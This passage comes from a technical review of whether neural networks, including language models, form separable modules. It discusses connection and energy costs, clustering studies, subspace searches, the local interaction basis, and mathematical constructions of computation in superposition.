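Basing the connection cost on the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. Combining a connection cost with varying goals produced more modularity than either did alone. Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each level of modularity and cost, and found that both modular and non-modular networks could perform perfectly. This helps explain why selection for performance alone did not lead to modules.

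The task's separable halves probably explain only part of the rise in Q, because a connection cost also raised Q, though by less, on a task that required information from the whole retina at once. The adaptation figures are also hard to attribute to modules alone, because networks that evolved with a connection cost had fewer connections to adjust.

A connection cost depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two neurons each send one signal to one neuron in the next layer, with a weight of 1. The weight matrix is then the 2×2 identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the signals' directions in the next layer turn by 45 degrees, each signal reaches both neurons there, and all four weights have size 0.71. The signals are still perpendicular and so perfectly separable, but two of the three usual costs have gone up:

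| Cost | Separate neurons | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2 | 2.83 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 2 |

A penalty on the number of connections or on absolute weights thus favours separate neurons even when sharing neurons does no harm. Weight decay, the penalty that ordinary training usually includes, applies to squared weights, which favours neither separate nor shared neurons in that case.

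The retina task also makes it easy to use separate neurons for each subtask. The networks had little to gain from superposition because every input required them to process both a left and a right half, and they had up to 14 neurons between input and output for a handful of subtasks. In a network with many more features than neurons, a connection cost can reduce the number of neurons that each feature uses, but it can't give every feature its own neuron unless the network drops some features.

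### Energy costs and the range of the data

In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when an energy cost gives each variable its own neurons. Their basic model encodes several variables in a larger number of neurons. The neurons' activity can't be negative, and a linear readout must recover every variable perfectly. Among networks that can do this, they looked for the one with the lowest energy, defined as the average sum of squared activities plus a multiple of the sum of squared weights. They call the result modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable.

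For encodings of a given size, the penalty on the weights is lowest whenever the variables have perpendicular directions, whether or not those directions line up with neurons. Alignment with neurons matters because activity can't be negative, so each neuron needs a bias large enough to keep its activity at or above zero, and that bias uses energy.

Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1, with an average of 0. A neuron that encodes one of them needs a bias of 1, so two separate neurons use 1² + 1² = 2 units of energy on their biases. A single neuron that encodes the sum of the variables needs a bias that offsets the sum's lowest value. If both variables can be −1 at once, this bias is 2 and uses 4 units, so separate neurons use less energy. If the variables are never very low together, and their sum never falls below −1.2, the shared neuron's bias uses only 1.44 units,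 so sharing uses less energy. The rest of the energy is the same either way, so the two arrangements use equal energy when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

The general theorem makes the same comparison for every possible mixture of the variables. The best representation is modular exactly when

(minᵢ w·sⁱ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ minᵢ sⱼⁱ)²

for every list of weights w with which a neuron could mix the variables. Here sⁱ holds the values of the variables in data point i, each measured from its average, and ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ is the average product of variables j and k. Each variable's sign is chosen so that its lowest value is no farther from the average than its highest. The left side is the bias cost of a mixed neuron, adjusted for correlations, and the right side is the bias cost of separate neurons.

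The condition holds if the data include every combination of the variables' extreme values. Dorrell and colleagues call this range independence. It is weaker than statistical independence because some combinations can be much more common than others. In one of their tests, removing a single data point from a corner of the range changed the best representation from modular to mixed.

Dorrell and colleagues use the condition to explain a puzzle about the entorhinal cortex, a brain region with neurons that track an animal's position. Butler and colleagues (2019) alternated between rewards in random places and rewards in set places, so every combination of position and reward was possible. The neurons still encoded only position. Boccara and colleagues (2019) kept the possible reward sites fixed for a whole day, which ruled out many combinations, and the neurons responded to a mixture of position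 and reward. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced both results in small trained networks. Neurons for position and reward stayed separate when some simulated rooms had random rewards, and became mixed when all the rooms had fixed ones.

An energy cost of this sort favours separate neurons over mere separability, but the theorem does not cover superposition, since it assumes more neurons than variables and perfect recovery of each variable. A calculation suggests that the pressure towards separate neurons is also weak where superposition is most useful. In the earlier example of two independent features, each present with probability p, a neuron that adds them uses 2p + 2p² units of energy on average, while two separate neurons use 2p in total. At p = 0.01, separating the features saves only 1 per cent, and it saves nothing if they never occur together.

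Ordinary training also lacks part of this pressure. The ReLU keeps activity non-negative and weight decay limits the weights, but training does not usually penalise activity. In one experiment, Dorrell and colleagues trained a non-linear network to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. The network separated the two variables only when the constraints were in place.

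### Adding the pressure to gradient training

If ordinary training contains little pressure towards separate neurons, its networks should show little modularity at that level. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this using clusterability, the share of a layer's total squared weight that connects neurons in the same cluster. With two clusters, the score expected by chance is 0.5, and the best division they found in a normally trained image classifier scored about 0.6. This casts doubt on premise 5 of the argument against modularity, that ordinary training exerts the pressure the prediction relies on. Training on varied data may resemble training on varying goals, but under gradient descent varying goals favour separability, which clusterability does not measure.

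Golechha and colleagues then divided the neurons into arbitrary clusters and rewarded the network during training for keeping its weights inside them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the clusters specialised in particular classes. One of the four clusters could identify deer by itself, and removing it left the network unable to identify them. Networks trained without the reward needed, on average, 61 per cent more parameters in the circuit for each class. The researchers saw no loss of performance in the models and tasks they tried.

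Other penalties had produced similar results. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that its penalty made networks more clusterable with little reduction in accuracy. In *Seeing is Believing* (2023), Liu, Gan and Tegmark gave neurons positions in space and penalised long connections, which produced visible modules on many simple tasks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions.

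Separating features into modules may sacrifice little capacity in these experiments because the tasks are small and need few features. Golechha and colleagues expect modularity to reduce what a layer can represent, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If a layer has room for e¹⁰ (about 22,000) such directions, each half has room for only e⁵ (about 150), so splitting the layer into two closed halves would reduce the total to about 300. Golechha and colleagues leave open how large the loss is for harder tasks and larger models.

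The clearest evidence about connection costs in language models comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. This limit on the number of connections is a strict connection cost, but it doesn't encourage the connections to form clusters.

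The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, to see how the models performed them. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its loss below a target. The circuits that remained had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings needed only nine connections. Removing everything else preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit severely damaged it. A double dissociation would also require that removing the circuit leave performance on the other tasks intact.

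These circuits are strong evidence of sparse use, but weaker evidence of grouping. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses only nine of them, so most serve something else. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, six components have 283 connections to the rest of the network. A penalty on the number of connections can make the circuit for each job small and readable without clearly separating it from the rest of the network.

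Gao and colleagues found that sparse models, too, still spread some concepts over several components that also did other jobs, especially in the more complex tasks, though much less than dense models did. They suggest that a little superposition among small groups of components may be useful enough to persist, or that their models were too narrow to avoid it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in dense models.

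Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability, and the team had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. This figure overstates the computing power needed to avoid superposition, because some of the inefficiency comes from neurons that stop activating during training and from the difficulty of computing efficiently with scattered weights. Adding neurons while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed made the models both more capable and easier to interpret, as one would expect if features share neurons partly because there are too few neurons.

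## Looking for modules in neurons and in subspaces

Ordinary training applies these pressures weakly or not at all, but the networks it produces may still be partly modular. Researchers first looked for modules made of neurons and found real clusters that were not fully separate from one another. They later searched in subspaces and separated functions that share the same neurons, though nobody has yet divided a whole language model this way.

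### Clusters of neurons

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper, Shlomi Hod and colleagues treated a trained network as a graph of neurons in which the strength of each connection is the absolute value of its weight. They used an algorithm to divide the neurons into clusters, usually twelve, and scored the division with the n-cut, an alternative to Q. The n-cut divided by the number of clusters is the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads out of it. They also scored copies of the network with the weights shuffled within each layer, to see whether the arrangement of the weights mattered or only their sizes.

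The image classifiers in the main experiments had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After training, pruning removed nine-tenths of the weights. When networks trained on handwritten digits were divided into ten clusters, 71 per cent of the connection weight crossed between clusters, compared with 74 per cent in the shuffled copies. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, widened the gap to 67 against 74 per cent. Every one of these networks was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies, so the effect was reliable, but most of the connection weight still crossed between clusters. An early version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

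The result also varied with the task and the number of clusters. With two clusters instead of ten, no network trained on digits or pictures of clothing was significantly clusterable. In the early version, five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were less clusterable than all their shuffled copies. Large classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger set of photographs, were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

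Filan and colleagues also tested the prediction about separable tasks. Each input showed two images side by side. In one version, the images came from random classes and the network had to give the last digit of the sum of their class numbers, so it needed to recognise each half and then combine the results. In the other, both images came from the same class, which the network had to identify. Networks trained to add were more clusterable than the others relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. This is modest support for the prediction. The addition task always uses both halves, so there is little benefit in their features sharing neurons, and one might have expected a larger effect.

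Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped the neurons of a layer by how similarly they behaved rather than by their weights, using Q to choose the groups. Some of their similarity measures compared how neurons respond to inputs, and others compared how neurons affect the output. Dropout again raised modularity sharply. The groups based on inputs agreed poorly with the groups based on outputs, so a layer may have no single division into modules, even when the modules are made of neurons.

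### Masks on single weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber argued that neurons are the wrong parts to examine. They compared neurons to wires, because two functions can pass through the same neuron and still use different weights. To find the weights that a function needs, they froze a trained network and trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight. They trained the mask to remove as many weights as possible while keeping the function working.

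One of their networks added two separate pairs of numbers. Removing the weights needed for the first sum cut accuracy on it to 20 per cent and left accuracy on the second at 94 per cent. Removing the weights needed for the second sum cut accuracy on it to 21 per cent and left accuracy on the first at 92 per cent. This is a double dissociation between sets of weights, but the task made it easy because the two sums shared no inputs or outputs. Another network had to either add or multiply the same two numbers, depending on a signal. In that network, the weights needed for adding and for multiplying overlapped most in the input and output layers, and the researchers doubted that the two functions were separate enough to avoid interfering with each other.

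The networks specialised but did not reuse what they had learned. Each learned addition twice, although a single adder could have computed both sums. This happened even when a recurrent network, which processes its input over many time steps, received the pairs one after the other. Such a network is separable but lacks the reusable parts that make a modular design efficient.

Csordás and colleagues also trained one network on a series of tasks and froze the weights that each task had used. Later tasks shared few weights with earlier ones while spare weights remained, and many more once these ran out. Features in the toy model of superposition similarly share dimensions when there are more features than dimensions.

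### How a rotation hides modules

Clustering can miss modules that don't line up with neurons. Suppose a linear network has two inputs, a and b, two hidden neurons and two outputs. One circuit copies a to the first output through the first hidden neuron, and the other copies b to the second output through the second hidden neuron. Each circuit has two connections of weight 1, so dividing the neurons by circuit gives Q = 0.5.

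Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, and rotate the weights that read from it to match. The hidden neurons become

h₁ = 0.71(a − b)

h₂ = 0.71(a + b)

and the outputs are 0.71(h₁ + h₂) = a and 0.71(h₂ − h₁) = b, exactly as before. But both hidden neurons now connect to every input and output with weights of the same size, and no division of this graph has a Q above 0. Removing the first hidden neuron makes both outputs (a + b)/2, which damages both jobs.

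The two circuits are still there, in perpendicular directions of the hidden layer. Increasing a raises both h₁ and h₂, while increasing b lowers h₁ and raises h₂. Removing a's direction sets the first output to 0 and leaves the second equal to b. Removing b's direction leaves the first output equal to a and sets the second to 0.

Masks on weights do better than clusters of neurons here. Each job needs only four of the eight connections, and the two sets don't overlap, because a and b have their own input and output neurons. In the middle of a deeper network, the layers on either side may be rotated too, by different angles. Every weight between them then contributes to both jobs, so a mask can't separate the jobs either.

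A ReLU on the hidden neurons limits how well a rotation can hide modules. If a = 1 and b = 3, the original network still outputs 1 and 3. In the rotated network, h₁ is −1.41, which the ReLU replaces with 0, and both outputs become 2. A large enough bias would keep h₁ positive, and the next layer could subtract it again, but the ReLU would then have no effect. Modules are therefore easiest to hide where activations pass through no non-linear function, or through one that is almost linear over the range in use. For example, tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, but it barely changes small inputs (tanh(0.3) is 0.29).

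### Rotation and superposition

If a network's neurons are polysemantic only because of rotation, finding the right axes is enough to separate its features. If the network also uses superposition, no choice of axes can separate them all.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, treats rotation as a trivial way of spreading information over neurons, because it leaves the geometry unchanged, and focuses on two other ways, composition and superposition. Suppose a layer has to represent objects with one of four colours and one of four shapes, using neurons that are either on or off. One neuron for every combination would take 16 neurons. Composition takes eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and every object turns on two of them. Numbering the 16 objects in binary takes only four neurons. This is the extreme case of superposition, but a weighted sum of the neurons can no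 longer pick out most colours or shapes.

Composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. A layer of m binary neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns of activity. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so the layer can represent at most m of them. If only one feature occurs at a time, the layer can represent up to 2ᵐ features. Networks can mix the two strategies when features are sparse.

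One of the mixed codes Olah discusses packs the colours into one superposition and the shapes into another, so "green" is a combination of two neurons and "square" is a combination of two different ones. If the colour and shape groups share no neurons, each property has its own module despite the superposition, so a search for modules can succeed even if it can't find the individual features.

### Searching for separable subspaces

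In October 2026, Saha and colleagues published a search for modules that don't line up with neurons. It multiplies a layer's activations h by a square matrix T and cuts the result, z = Th, into three blocks. One block is for function A, one is for function B, and a residual block holds everything else. They compared three kinds of matrix, each allowing more than the one before:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
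- An orthogonal matrix rotates the layer, so each block is a subspace perpendicular to the others.
- An invertible matrix can also stretch and shear, so the subspaces need not be perpendicular. The researchers limited the ratio between the greatest and the least stretch.

They trained the matrix in one of two ways. For recurrent networks with known tasks, a linear readout of each block had to give the right answers on that block's task. For vision and language models, they used pairs of inputs that were alike in only one respect. For instance, training pulled together the content blocks of two pictures that showed the same scene in different artistic styles, and the style blocks of two pictures that showed different scenes in the same style.

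In the recurrent networks, they then tested each block by removing it. At every time step they set the block to zero, converted z back into ordinary activations and let the network continue. The double-dissociation index summarises the effects:

DDI = max(min(Δ₁, Δ₂) − max(δ₁, δ₂), 0)

Δ₁ is the drop in accuracy on the first task from removing that task's block, and δ₁ is the drop on the first task from removing the second task's block. Δ₂ and δ₂ are the corresponding drops for the second task. The index is above 0 only if the smaller of Δ₁ and Δ₂ exceeds the larger of δ₁ and δ₂.

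One set of networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which one to report. The table gives their average accuracy after removing each subspace that the invertible search found.

| Subspace removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87% | 87% |
| motion | 51% | 84% |
| colour | 85% | 56% |
| residual | 72% | 72% |

The smaller intended drop is 31 points and the larger unintended drop is 4, which gives an index of about 0.28. Guessing is right half the time, so the index could not have been much above 0.37 on this task. Sets of neurons and perpendicular subspaces both scored close to 0, whatever their size. Motion and colour were separable in these networks, but only along directions that are not perpendicular. The residual mattered to both tasks, so the separation was incomplete.

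The other networks had each learned eleven tasks. Saha and colleagues chose two that share no computation: pointing away from a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks that used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, 74 per cent of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, and removing sets of neurons gave an index of 0.59. In networks that used tanh, only 30 per cent specialised, and the index was 0.00. A search over other ways of dividing the neurons raised it only to 0.08. The index was 0.37 for perpendicular subspaces and 0.47 for subspaces from the invertible search.

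These results count against the third premise of the argument against modularity, that modules must consist of neurons. The difference between the two types of network also makes sense if non-linear functions tie modules to neurons. Softplus, like the ReLU, treats positive and negative inputs very differently, while tanh treats them alike and is nearly linear around zero. The experiment did not test this interpretation.

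### Could the search create the modules it finds?

A flexible enough search might separate any two functions, whether or not the network keeps them apart. This is a serious concern here because the training procedure saved whichever version of the matrix did best on a stand-in for the index, and 0.47 is the best score across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits the researchers tried.

Several controls suggest that the search did not create the separation. The search found almost no separation between tasks that share a computation. When one task was to compare two stimuli and the other was to make the same comparison with a delay, the best index was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. In the motion and colour networks, the average index in these tests was 0.26 for the learned matrices, compared with 0.001 for random matrices with the same amounts of stretch and 0.01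 for matrices trained on shuffled answers. For a vision model, training with random labels for content and style also produced no separation.

Removing a subspace is also a stricter test than reading information from it. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found single directions that explained about 77 per cent of the variance in the strength of each kind of evidence. Removing those directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks did not depend on the information there.

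### Vision and language models

For vision and language models, the researchers measured whether inputs that lie close together in a subspace share the property it is meant to represent, rather than removing subspaces. In the vision tests, every picture had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. The selectivity ratio for style is how often a picture's nearest neighbours in the style subspace share its style, divided by how often its nearest neighbours in the content subspace do. The ratio for content is defined the same way. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

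The language tests paired each sentence with paraphrases and with sentences that had the same grammar but different words. Here the score is the intended subspace's accuracy at finding a match minus the other subspace's accuracy, divided by the intended subspace's accuracy. It is 0 if both subspaces do equally well and 1 if only the intended one succeeds.

| Model | Score | Sets of neurons | Rotation | Invertible matrix |
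|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Base (vision) | selectivity ratio, style / content | 1.1 / 1.0 | 7.2 / 2.6 | 16.1 / 5.3 |
| Pythia 410M (language) | advantage, syntax / meaning | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL (language) | advantage, syntax / meaning | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

Most other vision models resembled Swin Base. The exception was the ResNet family, in which both ratios stayed below 1.3 even with an invertible matrix. Saha and colleagues note that the result for meaning is less surprising than the one for syntax, because paraphrases often share words. In comparisons with brain recordings, the style subspaces of vision models better predicted activity in early visual areas, while the content subspaces better predicted activity in higher areas that recognise objects.

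These tests show that one can read syntax and meaning from different subspaces, but as the motion and colour networks show, that doesn't guarantee that the language model uses the subspaces separately. Some of the invertible matrices for the vision model also stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, so they may have relied on differences too small to affect the model's later layers. As a next step for vision models, the researchers suggest removing the content subspace and testing whether the model can still judge texture but no longer recognise objects.

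Testing only two functions at a time can also miss superposition. In the toy model's pentagon, five features share a plane. An invertible matrix can place two neighbouring features, w₁ and w₂, on separate axes. Removing the first axis then erases w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged, and removing the second does the reverse, so the pair shows a perfect double dissociation even though the plane is in superposition. The damage appears only in the other three features. For example, the next feature round the pentagon is w₃ = 0.62w₂ − w₁, so removing w₁ turns it into a weaker copy of w₂.

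Two functions can therefore show a double dissociation even if all the functions in a layer interfere heavily with one another. Testing for a complete division would require finding a subspace for every function at once, then removing each subspace and checking the effect on all the other functions. Saha and colleagues leave the extension to more than two functions as an open question. Their method also requires researchers to name the functions beforehand and supply examples that differ only in those respects. This is reasonable for syntax and meaning, but the method would not reveal a module that nobody had thought to look for, such as one for unexpected goals.

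### The local interaction basis

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried two years earlier to find modules without naming any functions. Their method was a practical version of the one that Bushnaq and colleagues had derived from degeneracy in a network's weights. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, considered both explanations of polysemantic neurons and decided to test the simpler one. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions and that the features merely fail to line up with neurons. The method has four steps:

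1. In each layer, find the directions along which activations vary across the data. Drop those with almost no variation, and rescale the rest so that all vary equally.
2. Working backwards from the output, measure how changes along each direction affect the next layer. Rotate the axes so that each should interact with as few axes there as possible, and drop any direction that has no effect.
3. Draw a graph whose points are the new axes and whose edges show how strongly one axis influences another, averaged over the data.
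4. Use a clustering algorithm to find the division of this graph with the highest Q.

The second step uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix. It gives the sparsest interactions for a single input, but Bushnaq and colleagues had no proof that it does so for a whole dataset.

The researchers began with small transformers trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113). Such networks are known to represent numbers as waves of several frequencies. The calculations for different frequencies should hardly interact, so each frequency is a natural module. In one of five networks, the clusters mostly matched the frequencies, but the researchers had picked this network because it gave the clearest result, and they had adjusted a setting of the clustering algorithm for it. The other four had less distinct modules, and the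 researchers concluded that their clustering was not reliable.

The method did better at isolating single features in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. In every layer, it found one direction that accounted for almost all of the network's ability to tell animals from vehicles. Setting the activation along this direction to the average for the correct answer raised the network's accuracy on the ten classes from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. The network kept almost the same accuracy with just 25 connections between each pair of layers.

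None of these results held for the two language models the team tested, GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and a much smaller model trained on children's stories. The team found no evidence of modules in either. In GPT-2 small, the first four axes tracked a word's position in the text, but a random selection of the others had no clear meaning. The team could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the interactions with a fairly large rise in the loss, but even 5 per cent of the possible interactions between two layers of 768 axes is about 29,000. Axes from the first step alone allowed nearly as many removals, so the rotation had added little.

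### Why the method failed on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to their starting assumption. In the pentagon example, two axes can match at most two of the five features, so the other three have to be mixtures of both. If the five features belong to five circuits, each axis takes part in several of them. Averaged over many inputs, the axes then seem to interact with almost everything, even if each input uses only one circuit. The resulting interaction graph is dense and has no clear clusters, although the circuits may be quite distinct.

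This explanation fits the evidence for superposition in language models, but the experiment did not test it directly. A reader commenting on Apollo Research's summary of the work proposed another cause. Attention heads use the softmax function to divide their attention between positions in the text. When nearly all the attention goes to one position, small changes have almost no effect, so a method that relies on small changes could miss an important connection. The reply was that measuring the effects over a range of activations, from a baseline up to the actual values, had given similar results.

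The clustering step often failed to recover clear modules in the modular-addition networks, where the researchers knew what to expect. Its failure to find any in GPT-2 small is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

### How both results can hold

Superposition can occur inside separate subspaces, as in the code that packs colours in one place and shapes in another. Bushnaq and colleagues allow for this possibility. A language model might keep syntax in one subspace and meaning in another, with far more features than dimensions in each. The search by Saha and colleagues could find both subspaces without having to separate the features within them. The local interaction basis would still produce axes that each mix many features, making them hard to interpret.

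But this does not fully explain why the clustering found nothing. If syntax and meaning were uncorrelated, and each subspace influenced only the corresponding subspace in the next layer, the axes of the local interaction basis would generally stay inside one subspace or the other. The graph would then have two clusters, however tangled each was internally. So if the method was working properly, at least one of these conditions must be false. Both probably are, since grammar and meaning are correlated in ordinary text and the choice of the next word depends on both.

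The two studies also looked for different properties. One searched for separable subspaces, and the other clustered a graph to look for groups. Language models may keep syntax and meaning in separable subspaces while the computations that use them interact throughout the network.

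## How many separate circuits can share the same neurons

The argument against modularity assumes that circuits which share neurons interfere too strongly to be treated as separate. Researchers can't measure this directly in a language model because nobody has a list of its circuits. Several have instead started with circuits that are separate by design, written the weights of a network that runs them all on shared neurons, and calculated the interference. Such a network computes in superposition, which means it carries out more separate computations than a layer has neurons, with only a few active at once. These constructions show what is possible, but not whether training would produce it.

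### Many ANDs from few neurons

The simplest computation to pack into shared neurons is the logical AND of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Without sharing, a network needs one neuron for each AND.

The post *Computation in superposition* describes a network in which six neurons recognise the names of eight athletes. Each neuron receives the first and last names of four athletes and has a bias of −1, so it activates when the input combines a first name and a last name from those four. Each athlete has a different set of three neurons. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, while "Peyton Ruth", which mixes two athletes, activates only two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates real names from mixed ones. This scheme needs only 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

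The network in the post only outputs whether a name is real, but its six neurons also identify the athlete. The average of an athlete's three neurons is 1 when that athlete's name is present and at most 2/3 for any other name. So eight ANDs can be read from six neurons. This depends on sparse use, because if two athletes' names were present together, all three neurons of an absent athlete could activate.

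*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to the ANDs of every pair of features. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs. In this construction, each neuron connects to a random selection of features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its features are on. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the neurons that connect to both features.

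Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, and each has a 5 per cent chance of connecting to any given feature. About 25 neurons then connect to both features in any pair. If both features are on, all 25 neurons activate, and their average activation is at least 1. If only one is on, together with one unrelated feature, usually only one or two of the 25 activate, because they must also connect to the unrelated feature. The average is then about 0.05. The layer typically computes nearly half a million ANDs to within a few per cent, using about one neuron for every 50 ANDs.

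Guaranteeing a small error for every pair on every sparse input takes more neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that the error stays below ε if the number of neurons is proportional to log⁸m/ε², where m is the number of features. This number grows very slowly with m, but it is large even when m is moderate. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features, with logarithms to base 2. If the unstated constant is 1, the formula then gives about 400 billion neurons at ε = 1/4, which is only slightly fewer than the 500 billion needed to give every pair its own neuron.

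These figures assume that each input feature has its own input line. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons has to grow roughly as the square root of m. That is still far fewer neurons than pairs, since the number of pairs grows as m².

Hänni and colleagues also prove that every AND can be read this way from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. Being able to read a function from a layer is therefore poor evidence that the network has a circuit for it.

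### Keeping errors from building up

In a network with several layers, each layer has to work with the previous layer's errors. Hänni and colleagues therefore require a reading of every feature to be within ε of the correct value on every input. They show that it isn't enough for a plane to separate the inputs with a feature from those without it, because some inputs may lie arbitrarily close to the plane. The next layer may then be unable to compute an AND that uses the feature.

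Even then, the errors can grow exponentially with depth. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors. A correction layer takes a noisy, packed set of on/off features and returns the same set with less noise. With these layers, a network with n neurons per layer can run a logical circuit about n¹·⁵ wide, up to logarithmic factors, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the proof is only a sketch.

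### What counting bits rules out

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found an upper limit that applies to any such scheme. A network's weights have to specify which functions it computes. Suppose the task is to compute K particular ANDs and return them in a particular order. There are at least K! such tasks, so the weights must contain about log₂(K!) bits, which is roughly K log₂K. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and a layer of n neurons has n² weights, n must be at least proportional to √(K log K), so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n functions.

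For a million ANDs, log₂(K!) is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, this takes 2.3 million weights, or one square layer of about 1,500 neurons. The argument holds however the network works, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that are wrong on a fixed share, below half, of their test inputs. Storage has no comparable limit, since the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width.

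Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the limit. Its neuron count is proportional to √K log K, and it makes no errors if at most two inputs are on. Each AND gets a random set of neurons, which they call an output channel, and both of its inputs connect to that set. These neurons activate strongly only if both inputs are on. The network then averages over the channel, encodes the results in a new packed form, and applies a threshold that sets small values to 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1. Because no error remains, any number of these steps can follow one another.

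An input that takes part in many ANDs would connect to too many channels and cause noise in all of them. The construction therefore gives each such input its own random code, which all its ANDs reuse, much as in the network of Hänni and colleagues. Allowing v inputs to be active at once increases the required network size by a factor of about v2ᵛ log m, which for ten active inputs is more than 10,000 before multiplying by the logarithm.

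The all-pairs network seems to break this limit, because it uses far fewer than √K neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results concern different tasks. Computing every pair is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute, and the counting argument doesn't apply. The limit matters more for modularity, because circuits for unrelated jobs have unrelated weights, and a network has to hold the information in all of them.

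### Packing small networks into a larger one

A circuit for a real task does more than compute one AND and usually spans several layers. A 2025 construction handles such circuits by packing many small networks into a larger one. It replaced a 2024 version in which errors grew too quickly from layer to layer.

There are T circuits, each a small network with L layers of d neurons. The large network also has L layers, with D neurons each, and D is less than Td, so the circuits can't all have their own neurons. At most z circuits are active on any one input. Circuit t computes

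aₜˡ = ReLU(wₜˡ aₜˡ⁻¹)

where aₜˡ is the list of its activations in layer l and wₜˡ is its weight matrix. The large network computes

Aˡ = ReLU(Wˡ Aˡ⁻¹), with Wˡ = Σₜ Eₜˡ wₜˡ Uₜˡ⁻¹

The sum has one term for each circuit, in which U reads the circuit's activations from the shared neurons, w applies the circuit's own weights, and E writes the result to the shared neurons of the next layer. E copies each circuit neuron to S neurons of the large network, and U averages those S copies. The input is an exception, since the construction can place it anywhere without error.

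The designers chose which neurons to share so as to limit interference. Two neurons of the same circuit never share a neuron of the large network, because they are often active together. Two different circuits share at most one neuron there. The assignment also changes from layer to layer, so the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

One tested network had D = 1,000, d = 4, T = 557 and S = 6. Each circuit used 24 of the 1,000 neurons in a layer, and each neuron belonged to about 13 circuits. Each circuit shared neurons with roughly 74 other circuits.

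### Why most of the noise comes from inactive circuits

The designers divided the error in a circuit's activations into three parts:

- The overlap error is signal that leaks from an active circuit into a circuit with which it shares a neuron.
- The propagation error is error from the previous layer that passes through the weights into the next one.
- The ReLU error arises when interference turns on a neuron that should be off, or the reverse.

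The designers show that the ReLU error adds nothing beyond their estimates of the other two errors, which already assume the worst possible set of active neurons.

If a circuit shares one of its six copies with an active circuit, it reads a sixth of that circuit's signal as overlap error. Most pairs of circuits share nothing, and the average squared error over all pairs is d/D times the squared signal, or 0.004 in the example. With z active circuits, the squared error is about zd/D in an inactive circuit and (z − 1)d/D in an active one.

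The propagation error is larger because a circuit's weights stay in the network when the circuit is inactive. The leaked signal in each inactive circuit passes through that circuit's weights and then leaks back into the active circuits. There are about T inactive circuits. Each contains a squared error of zd/D and passes on a fraction d/D of it, which gives a total of

T × (zd/D) × (d/D) = zTd²/D²

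This error is absent from the first layer because the input is exact, so experiments on networks with a single computing layer can't detect it. From the second layer on, it is the main error in the active circuits. It exceeds their overlap error by a factor of at least Td/D, which is the number of circuit neurons per network neuron and is above 1 whenever circuits have to share neurons. The error accumulates across layers, reaching about (l − 1)zTd²/D² in layer l.

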